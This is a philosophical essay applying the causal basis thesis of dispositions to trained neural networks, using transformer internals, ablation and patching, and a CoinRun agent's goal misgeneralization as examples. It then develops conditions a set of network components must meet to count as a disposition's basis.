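# The causal basis thesis applied to trained neural networks

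## Dispositions, causal bases and what happens inside a network

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Fragile things break when struck, soluble things dissolve in water, and cowardly people flee from danger. Philosophers usually suppose that some feature of the thing explains the response, as the bonding of a glass's atoms explains why it breaks. They call that feature the disposition's causal basis. In *Three theses about dispositions*, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) argued for the causal thesis, which holds that every disposition has a causal basis, even a disposition that produces its response only with a certain probability.

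The causal basis thesis applies to machines as well as to objects like glasses. An artificial neural network is a computer system that learns a task from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers often describe trained networks as disposed to behave in certain ways, and sometimes as disposed to pursue goals. If the thesis holds, some property of the network underlies each of these dispositions. Looking for that property requires terms from both the metaphysics of dispositions and the study of what happens inside networks.

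### A fragile glass and its causal basis

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, because to be fragile is to be such that it would shatter if something struck it. The striking is the stimulus, the condition that triggers the disposition. The shattering is the manifestation, the response the glass is disposed to give. Background conditions, such as the temperature of the room, also have to be right.

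McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, describes how a struck glass breaks. The blow warps the glass and strains its silicon bonds, and some of them break, setting off a chain reaction. This type of bonding is the causal basis of the glass's fragility. The same disposition can have a different basis in another object, since an eggshell is also fragile but has a very different structure from a wine glass. A single basis can also underlie more than one disposition, as it does in metals, which conduct electricity and heat on the same basis.

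Under the 1982 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) reproduces, a disposition's causal basis is the property or complex of properties that, together with the typical stimulus, is sufficient for the typical manifestation and causally operative in producing it. This is stricter than "the feature that explains the response". Given the laws of nature, anything that has the property and undergoes the stimulus must produce the manifestation. For probabilistic dispositions, the property and the stimulus need only be causally sufficient for the manifestation to have the chance it has. If a worn switch lights the lamp on nine presses out of ten, the basis is whatever about the switch makes the chance nine in ten when it is pressed.

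The philosopher David Lewis used a similar notion to analyze dispositions themselves. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), he required the basis to be intrinsic, meaning that it depends on the object itself and not on its surroundings. A weakling with an enormous, protective brother is dangerous to annoy, but the disposition that makes this dangerous belongs to the brother. Lewis also required the basis to include everything that the object's own properties contribute to causing the response. If a glass needs two properties, B and B′, to break when struck, then B alone is not a basis, even though it would be one of the causes of the breaking.

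Prior and colleagues also held a distinctness thesis, that a disposition is not identical to its causal basis. On their view, fragility is the property of having some basis or other for breaking, so the wine glass and the eggshell share it despite their different structures. David Armstrong instead identified each disposition with its basis. Lewis observed that one can leave this dispute open, since a fragile glass has both properties, whichever of them deserves the name "fragility". A bare disposition is one with no causal basis distinct from itself. McKitrick argues that bare dispositions are possible and suggests the electron's disposition to repel other negative charges as a candidate.

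Finking complicates any attempt to infer dispositions from behavior. A disposition is finked when the stimulus itself would remove or create it before the response is complete. One of Lewis's examples is in effect a live wire with a fast circuit breaker. The wire is disposed to electrocute anyone who touches it, but a touch trips the breaker, which cuts the current in time to prevent electrocution.

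A disposition is masked when something blocks its manifestation without removing the disposition itself. A glass in packing material keeps its bonding and, on the usual view, its fragility, but the packing stops it from breaking.

### One prompt through a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Its behavior depends on its architecture (how its parts connect) and its weights (the numbers that set the strength of each connection). Training adjusts the weights little by little until the predictions are good, as Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The weights then stay fixed, so the network uses the same ones for every input.

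In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) follow the prompt "The cat sat on the" through a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Less common words take several tokens. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, uses four for "Colosseum" (*PatchLens*, 2026). The transformer then converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage the vector for "cat" carries information only about that word.

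The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model under study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both add new vectors to the one already there. The running total at a token's position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write it as a sum. For a model of 32 layers, and leaving out some rescaling steps, the total at the end is

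*h*₃₂ = *h*₀ + (*a*₁ + *m*₁) + (*a*₂ + *m*₂) + … + (*a*₃₂ + *m*₃₂)

where *h*₀ is the token's initial vector, and *a* and *m* are the contributions of each layer's attention heads and MLP. The sum lets researchers credit each component with a share of the result. The shares are not independent of one another, though. Every component computes its term from the stream as earlier components have left it, so a change to *a*₁ can alter all the terms that follow.

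Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position, called the query, the key and the value. The better one position's query matches another position's key, the more of the second position's value the head adds to the stream at the first. In a model of this kind, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. For example, a head might bring information about "cat" to the position of "sat".

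An MLP processes each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a number from the stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. The numbers computed in the stream and inside the components are the model's activations.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It uses the final position because only that position has access to the whole prompt. The system then converts the logits into probabilities and picks a token, usually by sampling at random according to those probabilities. If the token is "mat", the system adds "mat" to the end of the prompt and repeats the computation on the longer text.

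The terms used for the glass also apply to a neural network. The prompt is the stimulus, and the text that comes out is the manifestation. The weights are the model's standing state, present even when it is idle, as the bonding is present in a glass that nothing has struck. Activations are events between the stimulus and the manifestation, comparable to the cracks that run through the glass. Goldstein and Levinstein draw the same contrast between temporary activations and the more permanent weights. The architecture also belongs with the standing state, while the computer that runs the model is closer to the temperature of the room.

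If an idle model has a disposition, the basis of that disposition must exist before the prompt arrives. It must therefore be a property of the weights as the architecture connects them, since a pattern of activations exists only while the model is processing something. This is easy to overlook because the field usually explains behavior in terms of circuits, which involve both weights and activations. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers take to produce a given behavior. Barez and colleagues define it relative to a fixed computation, as a part of the graph of operations that the model carries out. An attention head in a circuit has fixed matrices and produces new activations on every prompt, but only the matrices can belong to the basis.

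### Ablation and patching

One could find out what a glass's fragility depends on by changing the bonding and striking the glass again. Glassblowers do something close to this when they anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. Researchers have two interventions of the same general kind for neural networks.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher sets the component's output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to the value it takes on some other input, and then checks whether the behavior persists. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This is strong evidence that the model had been using the information.

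Patching replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on another input. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies this method to small transformers that predict the rank of an elliptic curve, a whole number associated with the curve. The researchers ran a model on a curve of rank 0 and on a curve of rank 1. They then copied one activation at a time from the first run into the second and measured how much the gap between the logits for the two answers changed, averaged over 200 pairs of curves. The input to these models has a position for each of a series of prime numbers, and in the first layer the positions for 31, 13 and 19 had the largest effect. These were not the primes that the model's heads attended to most.

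That mismatch illustrates a distinction *PatchLens* draws between observational techniques, which read a network's internal state, and interventional techniques, which change that state and measure the effect on the output. A classifier may decode a fact from a model's activations even if nothing later in the model depends on it. Interventions give more direct evidence about a causal basis, because a causal basis has to help cause the manifestation. Most interventions act on activations, however, so they reach the basis indirectly, through the events it gives rise to. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats single heads and neurons as units for analyzing the weights as well as the activations.

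### An agent disposed to reach a coin

A goal-disposition is a network's disposition to act, across a range of situations, in ways that bring about a certain outcome. A simple example, from the video game CoinRun, is an agent disposed to reach a coin wherever it lies. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well trained agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left of a level and the coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between that kill on contact. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. The same terms apply to the agent's network, although it is not a language model. The stimulus is a level containing a coin, which the network receives as a series of screen images. The weights turn each image into activations and then into a move, and the manifestation is the character reaching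 the coin.

One successful run does not show that an agent has this disposition. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents became good at getting it. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agents generally went past it to the end of the level. Every success in training had equally manifested a different disposition, to move right.

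The disposition could also have been to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right. The training levels could not have distinguished these three dispositions, because the coin, the wall and the right-hand end were in the same place.

Even a fair number of successes can be weak evidence that an agent is disposed to pursue the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent with the same kind of training reached a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent reached it in 55.50%. As Langosco and colleagues point out, a character that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. A single failure is also weak evidence that the agent lacks the disposition. If an obstacle kills the character on its way to the coin, the obstacle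 may have masked the disposition, as packing masks the fragility of a glass.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether behavior is goal-directed. They compare the probability of an agent's path if it is pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals, with the probability of the same path if it is following an arbitrary rule for choosing moves, averaged over such rules. Behavior counts as goal-directed when the first probability is higher. In a small grid world, a policy that reached the target wherever it lay was classed as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999, and so was a policy that always went to the target's old location. A policy that got stuck when its starting point changed scored 0.07. The test distinguishes competent pursuit of a goal from incompetent behavior, but finding out which goal an agent is pursuing still requires moving the target and observing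 where the agent goes.

Some agents pass this kind of trial. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were far more likely to go for the coin when it was placed randomly in as few as 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that was trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level and went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

Such an agent plausibly has the goal-disposition. According to the causal thesis, some property of its network, together with its observation of a level, causes the character to reach the coin, whether the coin is at the far end, on a ledge halfway or just behind the starting point. That property, the causal basis of the disposition, could be the whole weight set, a small, identifiable circuit that tracks the coin and steers the character towards it, or a distributed basis made up of many small contributions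 across the network.

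## The argument that every disposition has a causal basis

Prior and colleagues meant the causal thesis to hold for every possible disposition. Inspecting particular objects, such as glasses and eggshells, could not establish so broad a claim, so they argued from what it means to have a disposition. They first considered deterministic worlds, in which the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens, and then indeterministic worlds, in which they do not. Every possible world is of one kind or the other, so a thesis that holds in both kinds holds in all of them.

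### From a knock to a property of the glass

The argument starts from a simple reading of fragility, on which a glass's fragility is nothing more than the fact that it would break shortly after a knock. Philosophers usually assess claims about what would happen using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. When nobody knocks the glass, the claim that it would break is true if it breaks in the nearest world where someone does, which is the one that otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual world.

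McKitrick lays out, premise by premise, the half of the argument that assumes the actual world is deterministic. In condensed form, it runs as follows.

1. In the nearest world where someone knocks the glass, it breaks. Otherwise it would not be fragile.
2. That world is deterministic too and has the same laws, since any other world would depart from the actual one more than the knock requires.
3. So the laws and the earlier state of that world settle that the glass breaks.
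4. So the breaking has a sufficient condition that operates as its cause.
5. So the glass has a causal basis, a property that belongs to this sufficient cause along with the knock.

The same argument applies to other dispositions. If we replace "breaks" with "dissolves" and the knock with "enters water", the same steps lead to the conclusion that solubility has a causal basis. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue separately that in indeterministic worlds, a disposition to respond with a certain probability also has a causal basis.

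The first three steps follow from the simple reading of fragility and the usual treatment of nearest worlds. The step from 3 to 4 is larger, because it infers a claim about causes from a claim about what the laws determine. The step from 4 to 5 goes from a cause that could be anywhere to one that is partly in the glass.

### McKitrick's objections

Determinism does not by itself imply that every event has a cause. The 1982 paper describes it as the view that "sufficiently alike repetitions must lead to the same result". Lewis defined it as the condition that no two worlds obeying the actual laws match up to some moment and differ afterwards. Both definitions describe a pattern of events without mentioning causes. McKitrick argues that a world could follow such a pattern perfectly even if some of its events had no sufficient cause. Step 4 therefore also relies on the principle that every event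 has a cause.

The separate argument about indeterministic worlds does not help here, because it seems to concern events with probabilistic causes rather than uncaused events. McKitrick gives this omission little weight. An argument that worked in every world where all events have causes would still be impressive.

She thinks the step from a cause to a property of the glass has more serious problems. Step 4 doesn't rule out that the sufficient cause of the breaking lies entirely outside the glass. And even if the glass contributes a property in the world where someone knocks it, the actual glass, which nobody has knocked, might lack that property.

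An example from the literature on finks shows how this could happen. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined an "electro-fink" attached to a dead wire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the device detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live just in time. In the nearest world where a conductor touches the wire, current flows, partly because of a property of the wire. But the wire has this property only because of the touch, and in the actual world it is dead. Someone who followed the five steps would wrongly conclude that the actual wire is live and has a causal basis for conducting.

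The third objection is that a disposition might be its own causal basis. The definition of a causal basis allows this. McKitrick points out that if fragility were its own basis, it would be a cause of breaking, not of itself, so the idea is not circular.

Prior and colleagues have two further theses to set against this, the distinctness thesis and the impotence thesis, which holds that dispositions do not cause anything. If fragility causes nothing, it cannot be a basis. McKitrick replies that their case for impotence takes the causal thesis and the distinctness thesis as premises, so the impotence thesis cannot be used to support either of them. She also finds the case for distinctness too weak, because the structural differences among fragile objects show at most that some dispositions are not identical to their bases. A bare disposition could still exist elsewhere.

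All of these objections assume that manifestations have causes. Nolan's *Noncausal Dispositions* is about dispositions that don't fit this pattern. Widowhood illustrates the issue. If a married woman's husband died, she would become a widow at that moment, however far away he was, and no signal would have to reach her. If this counts as a disposition, no property of hers combines with the death to cause her widowhood, because her becoming a widow is not a further effect of the death. A defender of the causal thesis can reply that this is not a disposition, only a consequence of what "widow" means. The reply is reasonable, but it restricts the thesis to dispositions with causal manifestations, and it is less surprising that a cause exists for those.

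### Lewis's repair

In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis rejected the simple reading of fragility but still found the 1982 argument convincing, and he thought its reliance on that reading was a minor flaw. Most fragile things that are struck do break, and most of the others would break if struck, so one still has to posit causes for most of these breakings. This is a good reason to expect that fragile things generally have causal bases, but a weaker reason to think that every possible disposition has one, since a rule that mostly holds allows exceptions. For readers who were not persuaded, Lewis suggested setting aside any dispositions without bases and analyzing the rest.

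David Lewis's definition of a disposition includes a causal basis. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, an object is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it has an intrinsic property B such that, if the object underwent the stimulus and kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would jointly cause the response.

The definition gives the right results for both kinds of wire. The dead wire attached to the electro-fink has no suitable property before anyone touches it, so it is not disposed to conduct. A live wire with a fast circuit breaker has one, such as its free electrons. It would lose the current if someone touched it, but if someone touched it and it kept the relevant property, the current would flow. Lewis pointed out that these two claims are compatible. The second describes a more far-fetched situation, but we can still ask what would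 happen in it.

Lewis also described a glass with a property, B₁, that would make it break when struck. But a blow would instantly replace B₁ with another property, B₂, that would make the glass break just as well. The glass breaks whenever someone strikes it, so we can't detect the replacement from its behavior. Yet the breaking does not manifest the fragility the glass had before the blow, whose causal basis was B₁. An object can therefore behave reliably while we are mistaken about which property is responsible.

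The requirement that B be intrinsic comes from the principle that duplicates under the same laws always have the same dispositions. If that is true, the basis has to be something duplicates share. Lewis defended the principle with an example in which a sorcerer is fond of one of two perfectly duplicate glasses. The sorcerer will cast a spell to make that glass unbreakable the instant anything strikes it, but until then he does nothing to it. Lewis judged that the two glasses are equally fragile, and that the disposition to protect belongs to the sorcerer.

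Intrinsic bases cause difficulties in other cases. A glass in packing material would keep its bonding if struck but would not break, so under Lewis's definition it is not disposed to break when struck. Lewis suggested specifying the stimulus more precisely. The packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, which is enough to explain why people call it fragile. The encyclopedia notes that this answer is in tension with the sorcerer's story. An unpacked duplicate is disposed to break when struck, so if the packed glass is not, two duplicates have different dispositions.

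McKitrick rejects the principle for some dispositions. A city may stop being vulnerable when someone builds a fortress around it, although nothing within the city has changed. If vulnerability is a disposition, it depends partly on something outside the thing that has it.

### Particles without parts

Lewis's definition counts something as a disposition only if it has a causal basis, so it cannot show that there are no bare dispositions. The best-known argument for bare dispositions comes from physics. Some particles may have no parts. A particle without parts has no internal structure that could explain its behavior, yet it reacts to its surroundings in characteristic ways, as an electron repels other electrons. Its dispositions therefore seem to be fundamental facts about it.

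McKitrick also questions whether negative charge is the basis of the disposition to repel other negative charges. It is hard to conceive of particles that have negative charge but are not disposed to repel each other. If there could be no such particles, then charge is itself dispositional and cannot be a separate basis for the disposition. Bauer lists McKitrick, George Molnar and Stephen Mumford among the philosophers who accept that bare dispositions, which he calls pure dispositions, are at least possible.

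In *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, Hoffman rejects the argument's inference from "no structure" to "no basis". He defends the claim that any physical object with a disposition must have it in virtue of some intrinsic characteristic. A characteristic can help explain why a law of nature holds, as the molecular structure of salt helps explain why salt dissolves. It can also explain why a particular object has a disposition, given the law. A particle without parts has no structure to provide the first kind of explanation. But if there is a law about how photons behave, the characteristic of being a photon explains, in the second way, why a particular particle is disposed to behave like that.

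Hoffman's answer saves the claim that something about the particle accounts for its dispositions, but it is less clear that this something is a causal basis. Ferreira Ruiz and Hundertmark (2024), in *What are the Causal Bases of Dispositions?*, propose that a causal basis has two defining roles: it is a possible cause of the manifestation, and it grounds the disposition, meaning that the object has the disposition in virtue of it. Being a photon could ground a disposition without being a separate cause of anything the photon does. McKitrick's test raises a further problem, because it counts two properties as distinct only if having one does not entail having the other. If nothing could be an electron without being disposed to repel electrons, then being an electron is not a distinct basis for that disposition.

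Another argument against bare dispositions concerns what makes claims about unrealized situations true. A dry sugar cube would dissolve if someone put it in water, and ordinarily the cube's composition makes this true. If its solubility were bare, nothing about the cube except the solubility itself would make it true. Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar developed the argument in terms of possible worlds, which McKitrick's sugar cube can illustrate. Suppose the cube gets wet in two possible worlds, dissolving in one and staying whole in the other. If the cube is soluble, the actual world, where it stays dry, must be more similar to the world where it dissolves. But if the solubility is bare, no underlying feature of the three worlds accounts for this similarity, and Smith and Stoljar hold that similarity between worlds always depends on such features. McKitrick replies that this assumes the conclusion,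 because believers in bare dispositions already count the cube's being soluble in both worlds as a similarity between them.

The two sides disagree about whether facts about what a thing would do always need support from facts of another kind. The answer makes little difference for most objects. Armstrong allowed that the dispositions of basic particles might be ultimate, but, as Hoffman reports, he still held that any object with parts must be in some state that underlies its dispositions. A neural network running on a computer has many parts. If an electron's disposition to repel other electrons had no causal basis, the causal thesis would be false as a claim about everything, but the network's dispositions could still all have bases.

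### A network in place of the glass

Consider again an agent that heads for the coin wherever it lies. At each moment its network receives a screen image *x* and computes a score for every possible move:

scores = *f*(*W*, *x*)

where *W* is the weight set and *f* is the sequence of operations that the architecture prescribes. Suppose that the agent always makes the move with the highest score, so that chance plays no part. The same weights and the same image then give the same move, apart from small rounding differences that can arise when hardware adds numbers in a different order. The game's own rules decide how the move changes the next image, and the cycle repeats until the character reaches the coin or dies.

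The claim about what the agent would do is unusually easy to check, because a researcher can load the same weights as often as necessary and run them on levels the agent has never encountered. Nobody can strike a glass twice from the same starting state, so a judgment about the nearest world in which someone strikes it always involves some inference. Running the agent on new levels comes close to checking the nearest worlds one by one, although there are far too many possible levels to try them all.

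We can know that the agent's moves have causes without inferring it from determinism. Engineers built the computer to carry out the multiplications and additions in *f*, and they know how it does so. Researchers can also change the weights or overwrite an activation, measure any change in the scores, and repeat the trial. A sceptic could still maintain that the moves happen spontaneously and merely match the computation, but the same doubt would apply to every effect in physics.

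A comparison can also show that part of the cause lies in the network. The image, the game and the hardware all contribute to a move, but they can stay the same while the weights vary. Langosco and colleagues in effect made this comparison when they found that a few randomly placed coins in training made agents far more likely to go for the coin afterwards. Training had changed the weights, and the agents kept those weights in the new levels.

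John Mackie raised a possibility that would undermine this reasoning if it applied to networks. He imagined two glasses with all the same intrinsic features, only one of which breaks when knocked hard. In a variant, the glasses behave differently because they were made differently, though neither now bears any trace of how it was made. Hoffman replies that the glasses in the variant have the same dispositions. Both are disposed to break if struck and made by a certain method, but only one was made by that method.

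An engineer can copy a network's weights to a machine that had no part in the training. The copy gives the same images the same scores as the original does, because *f* does not depend on the history of the weights. Training affects what the network does only through the weights it produces. To that extent, networks also behave as Lewis's principle about duplicates predicts.

The electro-fink is a problem for networks only in special circumstances. Weights normally stay fixed after training, so a network uses the same weights throughout a level. This meets Lewis's condition that the object keep the property long enough for it to help cause the response. The condition might not be met if the system went on learning during the level, or if an operator, like the sorcerer, replaced the weights as soon as a coin appeared on the screen. In either case, a researcher would have to ask what the original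 weights would have done if they had stayed in place, and could find out by running a copy of them.

Another precaution from the debate over Lewis's definition does matter for neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. The sound provokes a nearby hater of styrofoam to tear the dish apart. The dish has a property that helps cause its destruction, but it is not fragile. Lewis responded that the manifestation of fragility is breaking through a direct and standard process. Similarly, a game could move the coin into the path of any character that runs to the right. The agent's weights would then help bring the character to the coin, but the agent would have no disposition to pursue it. For a goal-disposition, the standard process has to include the network's response to the coin's location.

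The possibility that the basis is the disposition itself is harder to exclude. Suppose the proposed basis is the property of running this architecture with these weights. Arithmetic then determines which move a given image produces. Having the property therefore entails having the disposition, so by McKitrick's test the two are not distinct and the disposition counts as bare. That result would be strange, because engineers can trace the machine's behavior through its operations one at a time.

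The trouble comes from how the basis is described. Saying that a machine runs a certain network already implies what it would compute from each input. One can instead describe the physical state that stores the weights, such as a pattern of electric charge in memory chips. That pattern implies nothing about moves in a game without the laws of physics and a description of the rest of the machine. Under this description, the basis is distinct from the disposition, just as the bonding of a glass is distinct from its fragility. Philosophers who think that charge has its powers essentially may object that the physical state still necessitates the disposition. But the same objection would make the fragility of an ordinary glass bare, and few people who ask about the basis of a network's behavior want a more distinct basis than the one a glass's fragility has.

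### How little the basis has to be like

A network that is disposed to pursue a coin therefore has a causal basis for doing so, whether or not one accepts the causal thesis for electrons. Prior and colleagues, in a passage McKitrick quotes, say they have argued only that such a basis exists, not that it is intrinsic or categorical. A categorical property, such as being square, does not seem to consist in what an object would do under particular conditions.

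The weights may well not be categorical. A weight sets how strongly one part of the network responds to another, and that sounds like a disposition. Armstrong similarly observed that to mention the molecular bonding of glass is to mention further dispositions of the bonded things. McKitrick allows a causal basis to be dispositional, so the weights can still qualify as one. Explaining an agent's pursuit of the coin by the dispositions of its components is still informative, just as it is informative to explain why a glass breaks by the behavior of its bonds.

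Whether the basis is intrinsic depends on which object has the disposition. Suppose a language model looks for the cheapest flight because a user tells it to. The network and the instruction together form a system that pursues cheap flights, but the network alone may have no such tendency. We can still attribute a disposition to the network alone by treating the instruction as part of the stimulus, much as Hoffman treated the method of manufacture as part of the conditions for breaking. The network is then disposed to look for cheap flights when instructed to, and the basis of that disposition can lie wholly within the weights. A tendency to pursue a goal under a wide variety of instructions would be a different disposition, even if both produced the same behavior on one occasion.

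The argument also gives no reason to expect a small basis. Step 5 requires that some property of the object, together with the stimulus, suffices for the manifestation. The complete set of weights meets that requirement for anything the network does, because the weights, the architecture and the input determine the scores. Someone who wanted to know why an agent goes for the coin would learn very little from this answer, because it would explain equally well why the agent jumps over obstacles and why it sometimes dies.

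More than one property may also qualify as the causal basis. McKitrick describes a crude scale that indicates only whether a package weighs more than 20 pounds. When a 21-pound package tips the scale, she sees no reason to choose between its weighing 21 pounds and its weighing over 20 pounds as the property that caused this. She doubts in general that each effect has a single privileged set of causes among an object's properties. The exact weights of a neural network raise the same issue. If an engineer could round them all to fewer digits without changing any of the agent's moves, having weights within the rounding range would suffice for the behavior, just as having the exact weights does.

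Goal-dispositions raise a further difficulty because they can manifest themselves in many ways, whereas Hoffman, to simplify his discussion, considers only dispositions that manifest themselves in one. An agent that pursues a coin may have to climb in one level, drop in another and turn back in a third. The argument applies to each level separately, and each time it yields a sufficient cause of the character's reaching the coin. But it doesn't show that the same part of the network is at work in every level. The agent might rely on one set of components when the coin is on a ledge and on another when it is behind the starting point, in which case only the whole set of weights would be sure to suffice in both.

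## What a set of components must do to count as the basis

A network that heads for a coin wherever the coin is has some causal basis for doing so, but we can't tell from the argument for that conclusion which parts of the network the basis includes. To identify them, we need a test that a set of components, S, can pass or fail. We can get one by turning each clause of the 1982 definition into a condition on S.

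A network with three units, A, B and C, can illustrate the conditions. Each unit's weights make it output 1 on the stimulus and 0 on any other input. The network adds the outputs and acts if the sum is at least 2. On the stimulus the sum is 3, so the network acts. Here, a unit "responds" if its weights make it output 1 on the stimulus. A unit has this property even while the network is idle, so the property can belong to a causal basis.

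### Sufficient, operative and possibly complex

The basis and the stimulus must together be sufficient for the manifestation. A, B and C together pass this test. Two of them also seem to pass it, because 1 + 1 = 2, but that depends on the third.

The basis must also be operative, which rules out properties that are merely present when the manifestation occurs. Suppose the network has a fourth unit, D, that also responds to the stimulus, but its connection to the sum has a weight of 0. A researcher could tell from D whether the stimulus has occurred, yet D contributes nothing to the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's gloss on the definition provides no way to exclude D.

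McKitrick's fuller proposal is that a property is causally efficacious only if it belongs to a set of properties that suffices for the effect and has no smaller subset that suffices. D belongs to no such set, because any sufficient set of units that includes D would still suffice without it.

McKitrick also identifies a flaw in the proposal. Suppose a refrigerator hums and also has the property of being such that if it hums, it lowers the temperature. These two properties together suffice for cooling and neither does alone, so the humming counts as efficacious although it cools nothing. We can make D count again in the same way, by pairing its response with the property of being such that if D responds, A and B do too. She suggests restricting the account to natural properties. For a network, restricting S to the weights of actual components helps by excluding artificial conditionals of this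 kind.

Finally, the basis can be a single property or a complex of properties. The definition doesn't limit the size of the complex or require it to be minimal, so a set can qualify even if a smaller set within it would have sufficed. McKitrick's account of efficacy doesn't change this, because A, B and C each belong to a sufficient pair, which makes every part of the complex of all three efficacious.

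The same is true if we replace the three units with 3,000 that each output 0.001 on the stimulus and keep the threshold at 2. The sum is still 3, any 2,000 units suffice, and removing one doesn't change what the network does. Yet every unit adds to the sum, and together the units satisfy all the clauses. The definition therefore allows a distributed basis, but only research on a particular network can settle whether it has one.

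### One unit, two or three

To test whether a set of components suffices for a behavior, researchers usually ablate everything outside it. The result depends on the value that replaces each ablated unit's output. Suppose three units each output 1, and the behavior occurs when their outputs sum to at least 2. If the replacement value is 0, any two units suffice and no single unit is necessary. If it is a resting value of 0.5, one unit suffices, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.

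In general, if *k* units remain and each removed unit outputs *r*, the network acts when

*k* + (3 − *k*)*r* ≥ 2

| Output of each removed unit | Smallest set that suffices |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | All three units |
| From 0 to just under 0.5 | Any two |
| From 0.5 to just under 2/3 | Any one |
| 2/3 or more | None (the network acts with every unit removed) |

If researchers use a unit's average output instead, the value is the proportion of inputs that contain the stimulus. If half of the inputs contain it, the average is 0.5 and one unit suffices. If a tenth do, the average is 0.1 and two units are needed. If three quarters do, the average is 0.75 and the network acts even when every unit's output is replaced. Researchers who use different inputs could therefore disagree about the smallest sufficient set even if they agree about every weight in the network.

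"S is sufficient" is therefore always short for "S is sufficient given some state of the rest of the network". A causal basis must also be sufficient, so we need to know which state the philosophical definition requires.

### What the definition requires of the rest

Every unit outputs 1 on the stimulus. If we hold the removed units at their actual value, one unit suffices, and so does the empty set.

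Holding the rest in its idle state does not work either, because if the part of the network that adds up the outputs stayed idle, the network would never act, whatever A, B and C did. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis rejected the similar idea that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck while its intrinsic character stayed the same. A glass that stayed the same in every respect could not bend or vibrate, so it would not break. In a network, the weights should stay fixed while the activations change as they normally would.

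A third option is to treat part of the network as background. Mackie (1965) observed in *Causes and Conditions* that the question "What causes influenza?" is incomplete. It can mean "What distinguishes people who catch influenza from people who do not?" or "Given that the virus is present, why do only some people fall ill?" He called the background assumed in such a question its causal field. If we put C in the field, we are asking why the network acts given that C outputs 1, and A alone is enough. That is a reasonable question, but its answer is not the causal basis, because Lewis required a basis to be complete as far as the object's own properties are concerned. The basis must therefore include C, although the power supply can stay in the background.

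Prior and colleagues' definition leads to the same conclusion. A property is sufficient only if everything that has it produces the manifestation under the stimulus. In a network where A and B respond but C outputs −1 on the stimulus, the sum is 1, so the network does not act. The property that A and B respond is therefore not sufficient. A sufficient property would be that A and B respond and C does not output less than 0.

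S must therefore work in every state of the rest of the network that the description of the basis allows, not just when the removed units are set to one particular value. If S works only when the rest stays within a certain range, the basis has to include that restriction. Lewis explicitly allowed absences in a basis, so the basis can include the fact that nothing else subtracts from the sum. An ablation experiment with a single replacement value tests only one of the allowed states.

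So a basis can be local in one respect and not in another. Two units may do all the necessary adding, but the complete basis still includes a condition on everything else that could change the sum.

### Mackie's needed parts

The definition allows unnecessary parts, so a more informative answer requires a further condition. Mackie's account of causes suggests one. When experts say that a short circuit caused a house fire, they know that it was not sufficient by itself, because the fire also required inflammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. The short circuit was not necessary either, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. Mackie concluded that a cause is often an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. He called such a part an INUS condition, from the initials. "Necessary" here means that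 the other parts of the condition would not suffice without it, although something else might have taken its place.

Suppose A, B and C can output only 0 or 1. The sufficient conditions without redundant parts are then the pairs A and B, A and C, and B and C. Each unit is a needed part of two pairs, so all three are INUS conditions, while the idle unit D is not.

For a claim about what caused a particular event, however, Mackie also required that any sufficient condition that does not include the supposed cause was absent. On the stimulus, all three pairs are present. B and C would have been enough without A, so A did not cause the action. The same reasoning rules out B and C as causes too, so none of the network's units caused it to act.

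Mackie's account does allow some redundancy. In one of his examples, an injury keeps a cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, out of the second innings, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either the missing batsman or the dropped catch would have been enough to lose the match, but the injury was part of both sufficient conditions, so it still caused the loss. In the network, no unit belongs to all three pairs, so nothing corresponds to the injury. Mackie acknowledged that in special cases a cause may be neither necessary nor non-redundant. A network with spare units is such a case, so it is better to require only that each part be needed in some sufficient set.

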